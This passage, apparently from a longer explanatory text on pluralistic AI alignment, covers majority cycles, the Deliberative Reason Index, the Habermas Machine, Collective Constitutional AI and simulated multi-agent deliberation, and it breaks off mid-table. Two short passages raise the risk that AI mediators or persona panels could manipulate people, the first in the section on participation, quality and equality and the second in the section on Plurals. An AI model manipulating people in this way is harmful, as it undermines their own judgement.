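A developer who holds a discussion can collect three sets of judgements from the same people: each person's view beforehand, the group's decision, and each person's view afterwards. Suppose a panel rates how acceptable it is for a chatbot to take sides on assisted dying. The members' ratings average 6 out of 10 before the discussion, the group agrees on 4, and the members' private ratings afterwards average 6 again. A system trained on the group's decision would be more cautious than the panel's members say they want in private.

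The group's decision still deserves weight because everyone has to live with the same chatbot, and people can sincerely accept a common rule that they would not choose for themselves. Someone who keeps nine points when deciding alone may think that a group should give more. If people return to their earlier views in private, that doesn't prove they were insincere when they decided as a group.

The participants in these experiments had to produce a joint answer, and Keshmirian notes that they may have agreed to verdicts without being persuaded. The same worry applies when an AI drafts the statement that a group is asked to accept.

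The verdict people give privately after discussion is the best evidence of their considered judgement, because they have heard the reasons and no longer need to agree with anyone. For a shared policy, a developer could also ask each person privately whether they would accept the group's decision as the rule for everyone. Neither Keshmirian nor Jachimowicz and Puppe asked this, so their results do not show whether participants rejected the group's decision or only preferred something else for themselves.

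The developer would also need a comparison group that judges the same responses twice without discussing them. Otherwise, the developer could mistake people's ordinary inconsistency for an effect of deliberation.

### Can discussion prevent majority cycles?

Even if people go on disagreeing, discussion might make their judgements easier to combine. Suppose three annotators rank the responses about assisted dying, where A takes a side, B sets out both sides and C declines to answer:

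| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is called a majority cycle. Whichever response the developer picks, a majority would prefer another. The Copeland and Borda rules don't help, because both give all three responses the same score.

In the 1940s, the economist Duncan Black showed that such cycles cannot occur when preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options can be arranged in a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With three options, nobody can rank the middle one last. Here the order could be A, B, C, based on how far the chatbot commits itself. Annotators 1 and 2 fit this order, but annotator 3 ranks B last, perhaps because a balanced answer seems to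 treat a weak argument as equal to a strong one. No other order works either, because each response is somebody's last choice.

Suppose a discussion convinces annotator 3 that a balanced answer is closer to a refusal than open advocacy is. Annotator 3's ranking becomes C, B, A. B now beats both A and C by two votes to one, although each annotator still has a different favourite. In general, when an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences, the favourite of the person in the middle of the line beats every other option.

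This does not guarantee a compromise. The hundred rankings in the running example were single-peaked from the start because nobody put B last. The person in the middle is one of the 55 who prefer A, so A wins.

In 2013, Christian List, Robert Luskin and colleagues tested whether discussion brings preferences closer to this condition. They used deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people answers a survey before and after learning about an issue and discussing it. For each poll, they looked for the line that fitted the largest share of participants' rankings. That share tended to rise after deliberation, especially on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively.

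These results only indirectly support the claim that deliberation makes cycles rarer. Even when a high share of annotators fit a single line, a few others can create a cycle if the contests are close. Suppose 49 annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another 49 rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A line in the order A, B, C fits 98% of the annotators, but A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats C by 98 to 2, and C beats A by 51 to 49.

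Discussion can also create a cycle. If annotator 3 had started with C, B, A, another member might have argued that false balance misleads readers more than open advocacy does. If annotator 3 had then switched to C, A, B, the result would have been the cycle in the table. New considerations can make an issue harder to place on one line, particularly if people had thought about only one side of it before.

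The practical benefit is probably modest. If three annotators each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, a cycle would appear in 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

A shared line is one form of meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how considerations bear on the options. Two people might agree that a patient's right to choose counts in favour of assisted dying and that pressure on vulnerable people counts against it. They will still reach different conclusions if they weigh these considerations differently, but each can see why the other disagrees, and a developer can tell which consideration divides them.

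Simon Niemeyer and Francesca Veri developed the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) to try to measure this. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank the options. For each pair of participants, the researcher calculates two correlations, each between −1 and 1. The first, r, measures how far the pair agree on the considerations, and the second, q, measures how far they agree on the options. If people's preferences follow from their considerations in the same way, r and q should be similar.

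The original formula measures how far each pair lies from the line on which r equals q, which is |r − q| / √2, and then rescales the average. It simplifies to:

DRI = 1 − 2 × (the average of |r − q| over all pairs)

If two people have a correlation of 0.8 on considerations and 0.2 on preferences, the gap is 0.6 and the DRI is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. They largely agree about what matters but hardly agree about what to do. Perhaps one of them has not connected their reasons to their choice, or an important consideration is missing from the list. If a discussion raised their correlation on preferences to 0.7, the DRI would rise to 0.8.

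Researchers usually give the DRI a range of −1 to 1. The upper limit is right, but the formula permits scores below −1. Two people who agree perfectly on considerations but rank the options in opposite orders have a gap of 2, which gives a DRI of −3. If ten people agree on every consideration but split five against five with opposite rankings of the options, 25 of the 45 pairs have a gap of 2, and the DRI is about −1.22. A score of −1 therefore means only that the average gap is 1.

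The DRI suits pluralistic alignment in one respect, because it does not reward agreement as such. A pair with correlations of −0.8 on both measures scores 1, and so does a pair with 0.8 on both. But a pair with 0 on both also scores 1, though their answers may be unrelated. The pair in the example could also raise their score from −0.2 to 1 if their agreement on considerations fell from 0.8 to 0.2. A rise in the DRI is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the two correlations.

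A high score doesn't show that the reasoning is sound, since a group whose members all rely on the same false information can be perfectly consistent. Researchers have also calculated the index for language models, but those scores are not evidence about how people reason together.

### Polarisation, conformity and unequal voice

Group polarisation is the tendency of people to move further in the direction they already leaned after a discussion. Suppose five annotators all mildly favour assisted dying. If each knows a different argument for it and none knows a good one against it, they all leave with more reasons to favour it. Some may also move further because they want to match what the group seems to approve of. *The Dark Side of Morality* lists several effects that researchers have reported, including greater racial prejudice among people who were already moderately prejudiced, harsher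 punishments from juries, and more selfish decisions by groups.

The overall evidence is mixed. In the experiments by Navajas and colleagues, the group's average view became more extreme in 41.1% of debates and less extreme in 42.5%. The shifts towards moderation were larger, averaging 1.49 points compared with 1.11 for shifts towards the extremes. Some of the polarisation follows from the views group members started with. For example, a group that starts at 0, 9 and 10 has an average of 6.3, so adopting the middle person's 9 moves its average further from the centre.

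In Jachimowicz and Puppe's experiment, groups made up entirely of people who leaned selfish became less selfish. *The Dark Side of Morality* takes its evidence for selfish groups from a 2009 experiment on which Jachimowicz and Puppe partly modelled their own. Groups of like-minded people therefore don't always move in the same direction, even in similar games. The recipient may have mattered, because a donation to refugees raises a moral question that an ordinary division of money may not.

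Deliberative polls are designed to prevent polarisation. The organisers recruit a representative sample, provide balanced briefing materials, assign people at random to small moderated groups and let them question a panel of experts. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analyses two online polls held with Meta. The 2022 poll covered rules for virtual worlds and had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 poll covered generative AI and had 1,529 participants. Thousands of other people answered the same surveys without deliberating.

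Deliberation brought opinions closer together on most questions and further apart on some. In 2022, disagreement fell on 43 of the 71 questions after deliberation and rose on the other 28. Among people who did not deliberate, it rose on only two. In 2023, disagreement rose on four of 44 questions. Deliberation also helped people form opinions. The share of "no opinion" answers in 2022 fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among those who deliberated, and from 9.4% to 7.6% among those who did not.

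Goyal and colleagues also compared the order of participants, from most sceptical to most supportive, before and after deliberation. This order would stay the same if everyone moved a little towards the average, but it could change if people reconsidered the question and some sceptics became more supportive than some of the initial supporters. On 97% of questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, the order changed more among people who deliberated than among those who did not. The difference was modest. In 2022, the typical correlations imply that about 38% of pairs of people changed order after deliberation, compared with about 35% of pairs who had only answered the survey twice.

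The researchers interpret the extra reshuffling as genuine reconsideration, but conformity within small groups could also produce it. Suppose two people who start at 2 and 8 share a room and settle on 5, while two people in another room both stay at 4. The person who started at 2 now ranks above both people in the other room, but may have moved only to fit in. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare reshuffling within rooms with reshuffling between them.

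Experiments on moral dilemmas have produced conflicting results about how conformity works. Keshmirian found that groups' verdicts tended to follow the view most members held beforehand, but Curşeu, Fodor and colleagues (2020), in *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, found no significant majority influence on how utilitarian a group's verdict was, and traced the verdicts to influence from minorities. Deliberative polls reduce pressure from both majorities and minorities, because participants don't have to reach a joint verdict and they record their final opinions individually.

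Unequal participation is harder to remove. The online platform in these polls uses a visible queue and limits each turn to 45 seconds, which stops anyone from talking at length, but it can't make people join the queue. In a third poll, held in 2021 with 38 US colleges and universities, on average 28.4% of the participants in a room said nothing on a given topic.

Participants who stayed silent also changed their minds. Goyal and colleagues had a language model score each of 6,232 statements as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). When the average statement in a room was half a point more supportive, opinion in that room shifted about 0.8 points further in the proposal's favour on a 0–10 scale, and about 0.6 points further among those who had said nothing. The link was stronger when speakers supported their views with examples or anecdotes, but not when they introduced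 new ideas. The poll had no comparison group, and the briefing materials could have influenced both what people said and what they came to think. Still, the result suggests that personal experience may matter more in such discussions than new information.

If so, the people who speak influence those who don't, and the final survey records the silent participants' opinions but not their reasons. A developer who wants those reasons could ask everyone to write them down before the discussion starts, and have the moderator read some aloud.

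## How can AI help a group of people reach a statement they accept?

The Habermas Machine, built by Google DeepMind, is an AI mediator that drafts a statement it predicts a group of people will endorse, then revises it in response to their objections. The members of the group communicate privately with the machine and never talk to each other. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher whose work shaped the theory of deliberative democracy. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

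### How the Habermas Machine works

Groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Each member privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, reads one member's opinion at a time and predicts how that member would rank the candidates.
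4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winning statements.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's initial statement.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of it. The machine then goes through steps 2 to 4 again with the critiques as extra input, and the members rank the revised statements.
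7. Each member chooses between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

Much of this deliberative method is therefore aggregation, because the members only see statements that have already won a simulated election. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that this election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements. The reward model uses the same Bradley–Terry fitting as ordinary RLHF, but it also takes the member's opinion as an input, so it can predict that two people will rank the same statement differently.

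The voting rule is the Schulze method. Like the Copeland rule, it picks the statement that beats every other head to head, if one exists. If the majorities form a cycle, it gives more weight to the larger ones. Near-copies of a statement don't split its vote, which matters when a language model writes all the candidates.

This rule does not favour compromise. Suppose five people discuss how a chatbot should answer questions about assisted dying, and split three to two as the annotators did in the running example. The Schulze method picks A, the response that takes a side, although two members like it least. Those two can still explain their objections in their critiques. The machine might then write a new candidate, for example that a chatbot should set out both sides and give its own view only if the user asks. If just one of the other three prefers this to A, it beats A. A voting rule alone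 can only choose among the options it is given.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version that combined predicted scores instead of rankings. The researchers estimated how strongly each member would agree with a statement and tried several formulas for combining these estimates, from a plain average to the max-min rule. In tests with people, the choice of formula did not reliably change either the average or the lowest rating.

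Bakker and colleagues also secretly left some members' opinions out of the model's input. These members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement than members whose opinions were included. The statements therefore reflected what people had written and were not just agreeable text that would suit any group.

### Did people accept the statements?

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement that their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%.

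This is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might do better. The comparison also left out the critiques, so it tested only first drafts. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The machine's speed may matter more in practice, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

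A group of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than those written by human mediators. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The article's opening summary nevertheless lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages. This may refer to the finding that human mediators seemed more likely to write their own opinions into the statement.

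The critiques improved the statements. In three further experiments with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. To test whether this was only because they had put more work into it by then, the researchers asked 245 new participants to write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. Participants ranked that version's statements higher.

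### Did the groups become less divided?

Before and after each session, participants rated how much they agreed with a position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high". A group's agreement score is the gap between the share of members on one side and the share on the other. In a group of five, a four-to-one split scores 60 points (80 − 20) and a three-to-two split scores 20. In the same three experiments, the average score rose by about eight points. One person moving from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such move in every five groups. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

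Participants gave these answers individually, but at the end of the same session, so the answers don't show whether the new views lasted.

Reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this effect. In a comparison experiment, 372 participants rated each other's written opinions without seeing a group statement, and their agreement scores hardly changed. Participants could not reply to each other, though, so the experiment doesn't show how the machine compares with ordinary conversation. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. The quality of the mediated statement may therefore matter more than whether a person or a machine wrote it.

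Of the 1,047 discussions in the three main experiments, 803 began with some disagreement. On balance, people moved towards the majority view, but many moved towards the minority view. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%, depending on the experiment.

The researchers also estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the statements. They used a language model to turn every text into a list of numbers, drew a line between the numbers for a plain "agree" answer and those for a plain "disagree" answer, and measured each text's position along it. They then calculated which mix of majority and minority opinions best matched the group statement. People in the minority made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If majority opinions sat at +1 on the line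 and minority opinions at −1, this change would move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28.

This suggests that dissenters won concessions through their critiques. But the measure is rough, because a written opinion's place on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in the positions people reported. It also doesn't track whose reasons a text contains, only which side the text leans towards, so a statement could move closer to the minority by becoming vaguer.

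### A virtual citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly selected people who discuss a public issue, usually after hearing from experts. Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people who were representative of the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, social background and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023 and used the machine to discuss nine questions, but heard no experts. Agreement within groups rose as it had in the earlier experiments, and on five questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across the assembly:

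| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The statistical evidence is strong for the first two shifts and marginal for the others. Views on Brexit did not change.

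The machine might have pushed people in these directions, so the researchers tested whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side were more likely to move that way. They found no significant link. But this test compares groups, so it would miss a slant shared by every group's statements. The machine also doesn't check facts, so if the members of a group share a false belief about prisons, their statement may repeat it.

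### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics object to the machine's aim, however well it performs. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but sees problems with an artificial generator of consensus, including the kind of agreement it produces. Zaghouani (2026) summarises the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*: Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion and did not want discussion steered towards it as a goal. On this view, a group that comes to understand why it disagrees may have deliberated well, even if it finds no statement that everyone accepts.

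In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's design reflects a narrow view of democracy. Members contribute only four times, twice by writing and twice by evaluating statements, and they never have to justify themselves to each other. The process always ends with a winning statement, so a group cannot conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable. In the experiments, a language model generated the questions, and the designers removed those that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that people in a democracy should be able to decide what is open to debate, but concedes that a group could bring its own questions to the machine.

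Tessler and colleagues anticipated the objection to consensus and replied that a group statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". In the 2026 paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues add that a statement could identify where the group agrees and differs, and so set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation.

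This is a good reply to the charge that the machine must hide disagreement. But the machine selects statements for predicted approval, so it will describe a disagreement only if members are likely to prefer that to a statement that plays it down. A developer who cares about the disagreement could require every candidate statement to describe the main unresolved conflict, as Zaghouani proposes. The reply does not address Palomo Hernández's other objection, that members never respond to one another.

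Sætra similarly argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, a post for Communications of the ACM, that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand each other's values. The experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that in surveys after the sessions, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. People can learn what others think without respecting them more, but the low pressure is an advantage of private mediation, because people in face-to-face groups readily go along with a verdict and drop it later.

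### Does approval show that people reasoned together?

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) raises the objection that bears most directly on the evidence. People may endorse a statement because they have taken in each other's reasons, or because the machine found wording that everyone can tolerate. High approval fits both explanations, so Flechtner calls the result "underdetermined" rather than wrong.

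The changes in people's own positions are better evidence than their approval of a text, but they aren't conclusive, since people can move towards a group's position without adopting its reasons. Flechtner suggests a test like the DRI, which compares agreement on considerations with agreement on conclusions. Participants could rate a list of considerations about assisted dying before and after using the machine. If their conclusions converged but their ratings stayed the same and explained the conclusions no better than before, persuasive wording or conformity would be the more likely cause.

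How much this matters depends on what the statement is for. Two companies negotiating a contract need a text that both will sign, and it may not matter whether they sign for the same reasons. It matters more to a developer who wants to train a chatbot on people's considered judgements. If people approved a statement because it was vague, a model trained on it will have to fill in the details, and the developer can't tell from their approval which details they would accept.

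### Participation, quality and equality

The political scientist James Fishkin has argued that it is hard to combine wide participation, careful deliberation and political equality in one democratic process. Tessler, Evans and colleagues use this trilemma to discuss what AI mediation would need before governments could rely on it.

Language models can now read thousands of opinions at once, but nobody could easily check whether the resulting statement was faithful to those opinions. A statement that a thousand people accept may also say very little. The researchers therefore suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and then one for all the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage.

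Working in stages has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. A view that one person at each table holds could disappear in the first round, even though 100 people share it. If every stage simply followed its majority, a view that only 216 of the 1,000 people hold could win, with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Random seating makes this very unlikely, but it would not protect the view that one person in ten holds.

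An AI could improve the quality of deliberation by supplying vetted information, searching for evidence or helping people put their views into words before the group process starts. This would address the lack of expert testimony in the virtual assembly, but it would also give the AI more influence. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that a one-to-one coach that builds rapport with people could manipulate them. It can also be hard to correct errors without silencing an unpopular view.

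Each predicted ranking counts equally in the simulated election, but the predictions may not be equally accurate. If the reward model predicts poorly for people who write in non-standard English, the election will count votes they would not have cast. The researchers suggest showing participants the predictions and letting them correct mistakes, but acknowledge that people might misstate their opinions to sway the result.

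Zaghouani proposes letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them. To find out whose contribution shaped a clause, the system would remove one contribution, generate the text again and check whether the clause changed. This design has not yet been tested, but it could show whether an objection influenced the statement or only resembled part of it.

### Several statements instead of one

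A group that can't agree on one text could publish several. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, select a short list of statements, or slate, so that each person has one statement that represents them well. Their guarantee is called balanced justified representation. With n people and k statements, it requires the following:

- One can match every person to a statement so that each statement represents the same number of people, n/k, rounded up or down if necessary.
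- Under this matching, no group of at least n/k people has a justified complaint. A group has one if there is some possible statement, and some rating level, such that all its members would rate that statement at or above the level but rate their own statements below it.

If a slate of five statements represents 100 people, each statement represents 20 of them. Suppose 60 people want the law to permit assisted dying and 40 want it to forbid it, and everyone rates statements for their own side 4 and statements for the other side 0. A slate with four statements in favour and one against fails to meet the guarantee, because 20 opponents are represented by a statement they rate 0, and 20 people are enough for a complaint. A slate with three in favour and two against would meet it. However, if 15 people held a third view, they would not be guaranteed a statement of their own.

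In this method, a language model writes new statements and predicts how each person would rate them. The basic procedure searches for the statement that its 20 strongest supporters would all rate as highly as possible. It matches those 20 people to the statement, then repeats the search among the other 80.

The procedure meets this guarantee because, in any group of at least 20 people who would all rate some statement 4 or higher, at least one member is matched to a statement they would rate 4 or higher. When the procedure first matches a member of the group, the whole group is still available, so it could choose the statement they all rate highly. It chooses a different one only if all 20 people matched to it, including that member, would rate it 4 or higher.

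A sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), explains why each statement should represent an equal share of people. Otherwise, a slate could give one statement to each side of a proposal even if far more people supported it, and readers might think opinion was evenly split. The sequel also allows statements of different lengths, so that the space given to an opinion reflects how many people hold it. Response B in the running example lacks this safeguard, because a chatbot can set out both sides without indicating how common either view is.

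The proof assumes that the language model predicts ratings correctly and finds the best statement at every step. The follow-up paper relaxes the guarantee to allow a margin of error. Flechtner doubts that models predict people's preferences well enough on contested topics, where the method would be most useful. The evidence for this doubt is indirect, because it comes from how models answer surveys and deliberate with each other, not from how well they predict a person's ratings after reading that person's opinion. A developer could test the predictions directly by asking people to rate the statements the model matched them to.

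### From public votes to training principles

On Polis, an online platform, participants write short statements on a topic and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They can't reply to one another. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that this works with very large numbers of people but captures little of the reasoning behind their votes. Polis is therefore closer to aggregation than to deliberation, although participants see other people's ideas and can add their own.

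One of its measures, group-aware consensus, multiplies the rates of agreement within the groups. Suppose the software finds one group of 800 people and another of 200:

| | Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 95% | 20% | 80% | 0.19 |
| Statement Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

X has more supporters, but Y scores higher because both groups accept it. The smaller group counts as much as the larger one, as long as its members vote distinctively enough for the software to detect them as a group.

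Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used Polis in 2023 to draw up rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Collective Constitutional AI*:

1. About 1,000 US adults contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes.
2. The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements and kept those with enough support across the two groups that Polis had found. They rewrote these as principles, each telling a model which kind of response to choose. The list of principles is called a constitution.
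3. They trained a model on the constitution with Anthropic's existing method, Constitutional AI. In this method, a language model first revises its own responses to fit the principles. It then compares pairs of responses according to the principles, and its choices train a reward model in place of annotators' judgements.

People vote on general rules, and a model applies them to particular responses. This avoids asking the public for thousands of comparisons, but the result depends on how the model interprets the rules. Two people can both vote for "be honest" and disagree about what honesty requires when a dying patient asks about their prognosis.

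The public's constitution overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic had written. It put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and human judges found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test that covers nine social characteristics, including age, disability and religion. The two models gave similar answers to political survey questions.

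This is good evidence that a developer can use public input without making a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that public input makes a model fairer, because any gain in fairness could come from what the principles emphasised rather than from who wrote them. Anthropic could itself have written a rule about accessibility, for example. The tests also did not include the participants' own judgement of whether the trained model behaved as they had intended.

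Selecting for agreement across groups also excluded statements that put the common good ahead of individual liberty, or liberty ahead of the common good, because the groups disagreed about them. The constitution did include a principle in favour of balanced information that reflects all sides, which would steer a chatbot towards response B on assisted dying. People who think a balanced answer gives weak arguments too much credit would not find their objection in the constitution.

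## How is a deliberation simulated with language models?

In a simulated deliberation, a program sends a language model a persona and a question, stores the reply and includes it in the prompt for the next persona. Unlike the Habermas Machine and Polis, this doesn't require people to write opinions or cast votes. A single model can play every part, since only the persona and the visible messages change between prompts. Researchers call each part an agent.

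### The choices behind a simulation

Suppose a developer wants to simulate a discussion about whether a chatbot should take sides on assisted dying. The developer has at least six choices to make:

| Choice | Example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to represent | Doctors and disabled people, or a random sample of adults | Which arguments can come up |
| What to put in each persona | Age and region, or a long interview | How much members of one group differ |
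| Who sees whose words | Everyone, or only a small subgroup | Which arguments reach each agent |
| How many rounds to run | Three or ten | How far the agents drift from their starting views |
| Who summarises | Nobody, or a moderator model | Which objections stay in view |
| How to record the result | A vote, a judge's choice or a list of disagreements | Whether dissent is visible |

Some developers let a language model decide whom to represent. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a framework in which the model that plays the agents also generates their personas. This is convenient, but the discussion leaves out any group that the model overlooks. Flechtner instead built five personas from clusters of viewpoints and assigned one to each agent in every group of five. Rare views are then always included, but each is given to a fifth of the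 agents, however few people hold it.

Small details of a persona's prompt can have large effects. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that agents changed sides far less often when the discussion began with a one-line restatement of their starting position.

Agents can speak in turn, each seeing what others have said, or all write at once, which removes the effect of speaking order. In tests of idea generation, *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents that first wrote alone started with the most varied ideas, and that splitting a group into subgroups made critical exchanges last longer.

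Agents' views can converge even when the agents have no chance to persuade one another. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) ran the same 25 agents in a group and alone, with each solo agent seeing only its own earlier text. Over ten rounds on contested topics, the variance of the solo agents' stances fell by 44% on average. Groups lost more variance than their solo counterparts in 98 of 108 comparisons. They tended to move to one side rather than to a compromise, and in 53 runs every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side. The pattern of who could read whom affected how often this happened but did not determine whether it did.

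*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) explains how small drifts build up. If each exchange raises a group's average belief in a claim by 0.02, a group that starts at 0.4 reaches full certainty after 30 exchanges, whatever arguments it began with. In simulations based on the measured behaviour of eight models, populations of four of them became confident in false claims, and the shape of the network explained almost none of the outcome. Both studies used small models, with at most 9 billion parameters, and Dhayalkar tested factual claims rather than values. Larger models may drift less, but a developer still can't assume that ten rounds give a more considered result than three, and should run a solo version for comparison.

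Better prompts have so far been only a partial remedy for the loss of variety. Fadel and colleagues tried three strategies, which mostly delayed the loss by about one round. In one of them, an agent answers twice, with the opposing arguments in a different order each time, and changes its stance only if both answers move in the same direction.

A summariser can also steer the discussion. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) describes a set-up in which an extra model summarises each round and the program adds the summary to every agent's history. If the summary leaves out an objection, later speakers are less likely to answer it. The moderator in *OpenIIR* (2026) has even more influence, because it chooses who speaks next, what they should address and when a round ends. It also skips agents that have used up their text allowance, so that none can dominate.

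Finally, the same discussion can yield different results depending on how the developer records it. If twelve agents split seven to five in favour of taking sides, the developer would record a decision under majority vote but no agreement under a two-thirds threshold. A judge model might choose the minority's answer because the arguments for it are better.

### Plurals: panels drawn from survey data

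Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *Plurals*, built a software library that lets developers make most of these choices in a few lines of code. It has three components:

- **Agents** are language models, each with a task and, optionally, a persona. They can also have instructions for using other agents' responses, such as to give more weight to rational arguments or to value personal stories.
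- **Structures** determine what each agent sees. In an ensemble, agents answer separately. In a chain, each builds on earlier answers. In a debate, two agents alternate. In a graph, the developer draws arrows that show whose responses reach whom, and can give one agent more influence by connecting it to many others.
- **Moderators** are models that summarise the responses at the end.

To create a persona, the program can pick a real respondent from the American National Election Studies, a large US survey, and turn that person's demographic details and political views into a prompt. It uses the survey's sampling weights, so a large random panel should resemble the population in demographics and political views. A developer can also ask for a particular kind of person, such as a Californian under 40. But the survey concentrates on demographics and politics, so the model may have to fill in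 much of a persona's view on a question like assisted dying.

Ashkinaze and colleagues used simulated panels to write short proposals for particular audiences. Real members of each audience then chose between these proposals and ones that a model had written without a panel:

| Proposal | Participants | Chose the panel's version |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panel company | 20 conservatives | 88% |
| Charter school | 20 liberal parents | 69% |
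| Homeless shelter | 20 liberals | 66% |

For the solar company, ten simulated conservatives each described what they would want, and a moderator wrote a proposal based on their answers. In earlier trials, a model simply told to appeal to conservatives produced clichés, such as a company founded by a veteran. The personas raised more practical concerns. For the other two proposals, three simulated liberals criticised a first draft and another agent revised it.

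These results show that the procedure can produce more appealing text, but they are weak evidence that deliberation is the cause. The solar panel test, which had the best result, used an ensemble, so the agents never saw one another's answers. In the other tests, the critics commented on a draft but did not debate it with each other. The panel's versions also received extra feedback, so a fairer comparison would give the other model the same number of critiques from agents without personas.

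Appealing to an audience is also different from representing it. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the same technique could help someone persuade people of things that harm them. They describe Plurals as inspired by human deliberation and not as a substitute for it.

### Learning to Negotiate: discussion as training

A simulated discussion can also change the model that takes part in it. In *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2025) proposed collective agency as a training goal, defining it as the "infinite expansion of agency across spacetime". It has four inseparable aspects: knowledge, benevolence (helping others to act), power (the capacity to carry out intentions) and vitality (the ability to renew, grow and endure). Their model wrote several answers to a prompt, scored them itself and learned from the scores.

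The same team added discussion in *Learning to Negotiate* (2026). Training works as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, writes 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed personas. In one pair, the first persona always wants the cheapest option and the second wants to invest in premium resources.
2. Two copies of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, each take one persona and discuss a dilemma for up to seven turns. One copy is in training and the other is frozen.
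3. After each turn, GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have agreed on a concrete plan.
4. The copy in training writes a final answer, which GPT-4o-mini scores from 0 to 5 for collective agency. A discussion that ends without agreement scores 0.
5. Training makes the messages in high-scoring discussions more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely. The updates apply to the dialogue, not to the final answer, because the aim is to improve how the model negotiates.

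The program runs eight discussions of each dilemma and compares their scores. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one discussion scores 5, five score 4, one scores 3, and one fails to reach agreement and scores 0. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the best discussion gets +1.06 and the failed one gets −2.47. In this example, the penalty for failing to agree is more than twice as large as the bonus for the top score.

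The researchers compared the result with the original model and with a single-agent baseline, the same model trained by their earlier method. Another language model, GPT-5.2, judged pairs of answers:

| How often the first model won | Collective agency, conflict questions | Collective agency, open-ended questions | Conflict resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
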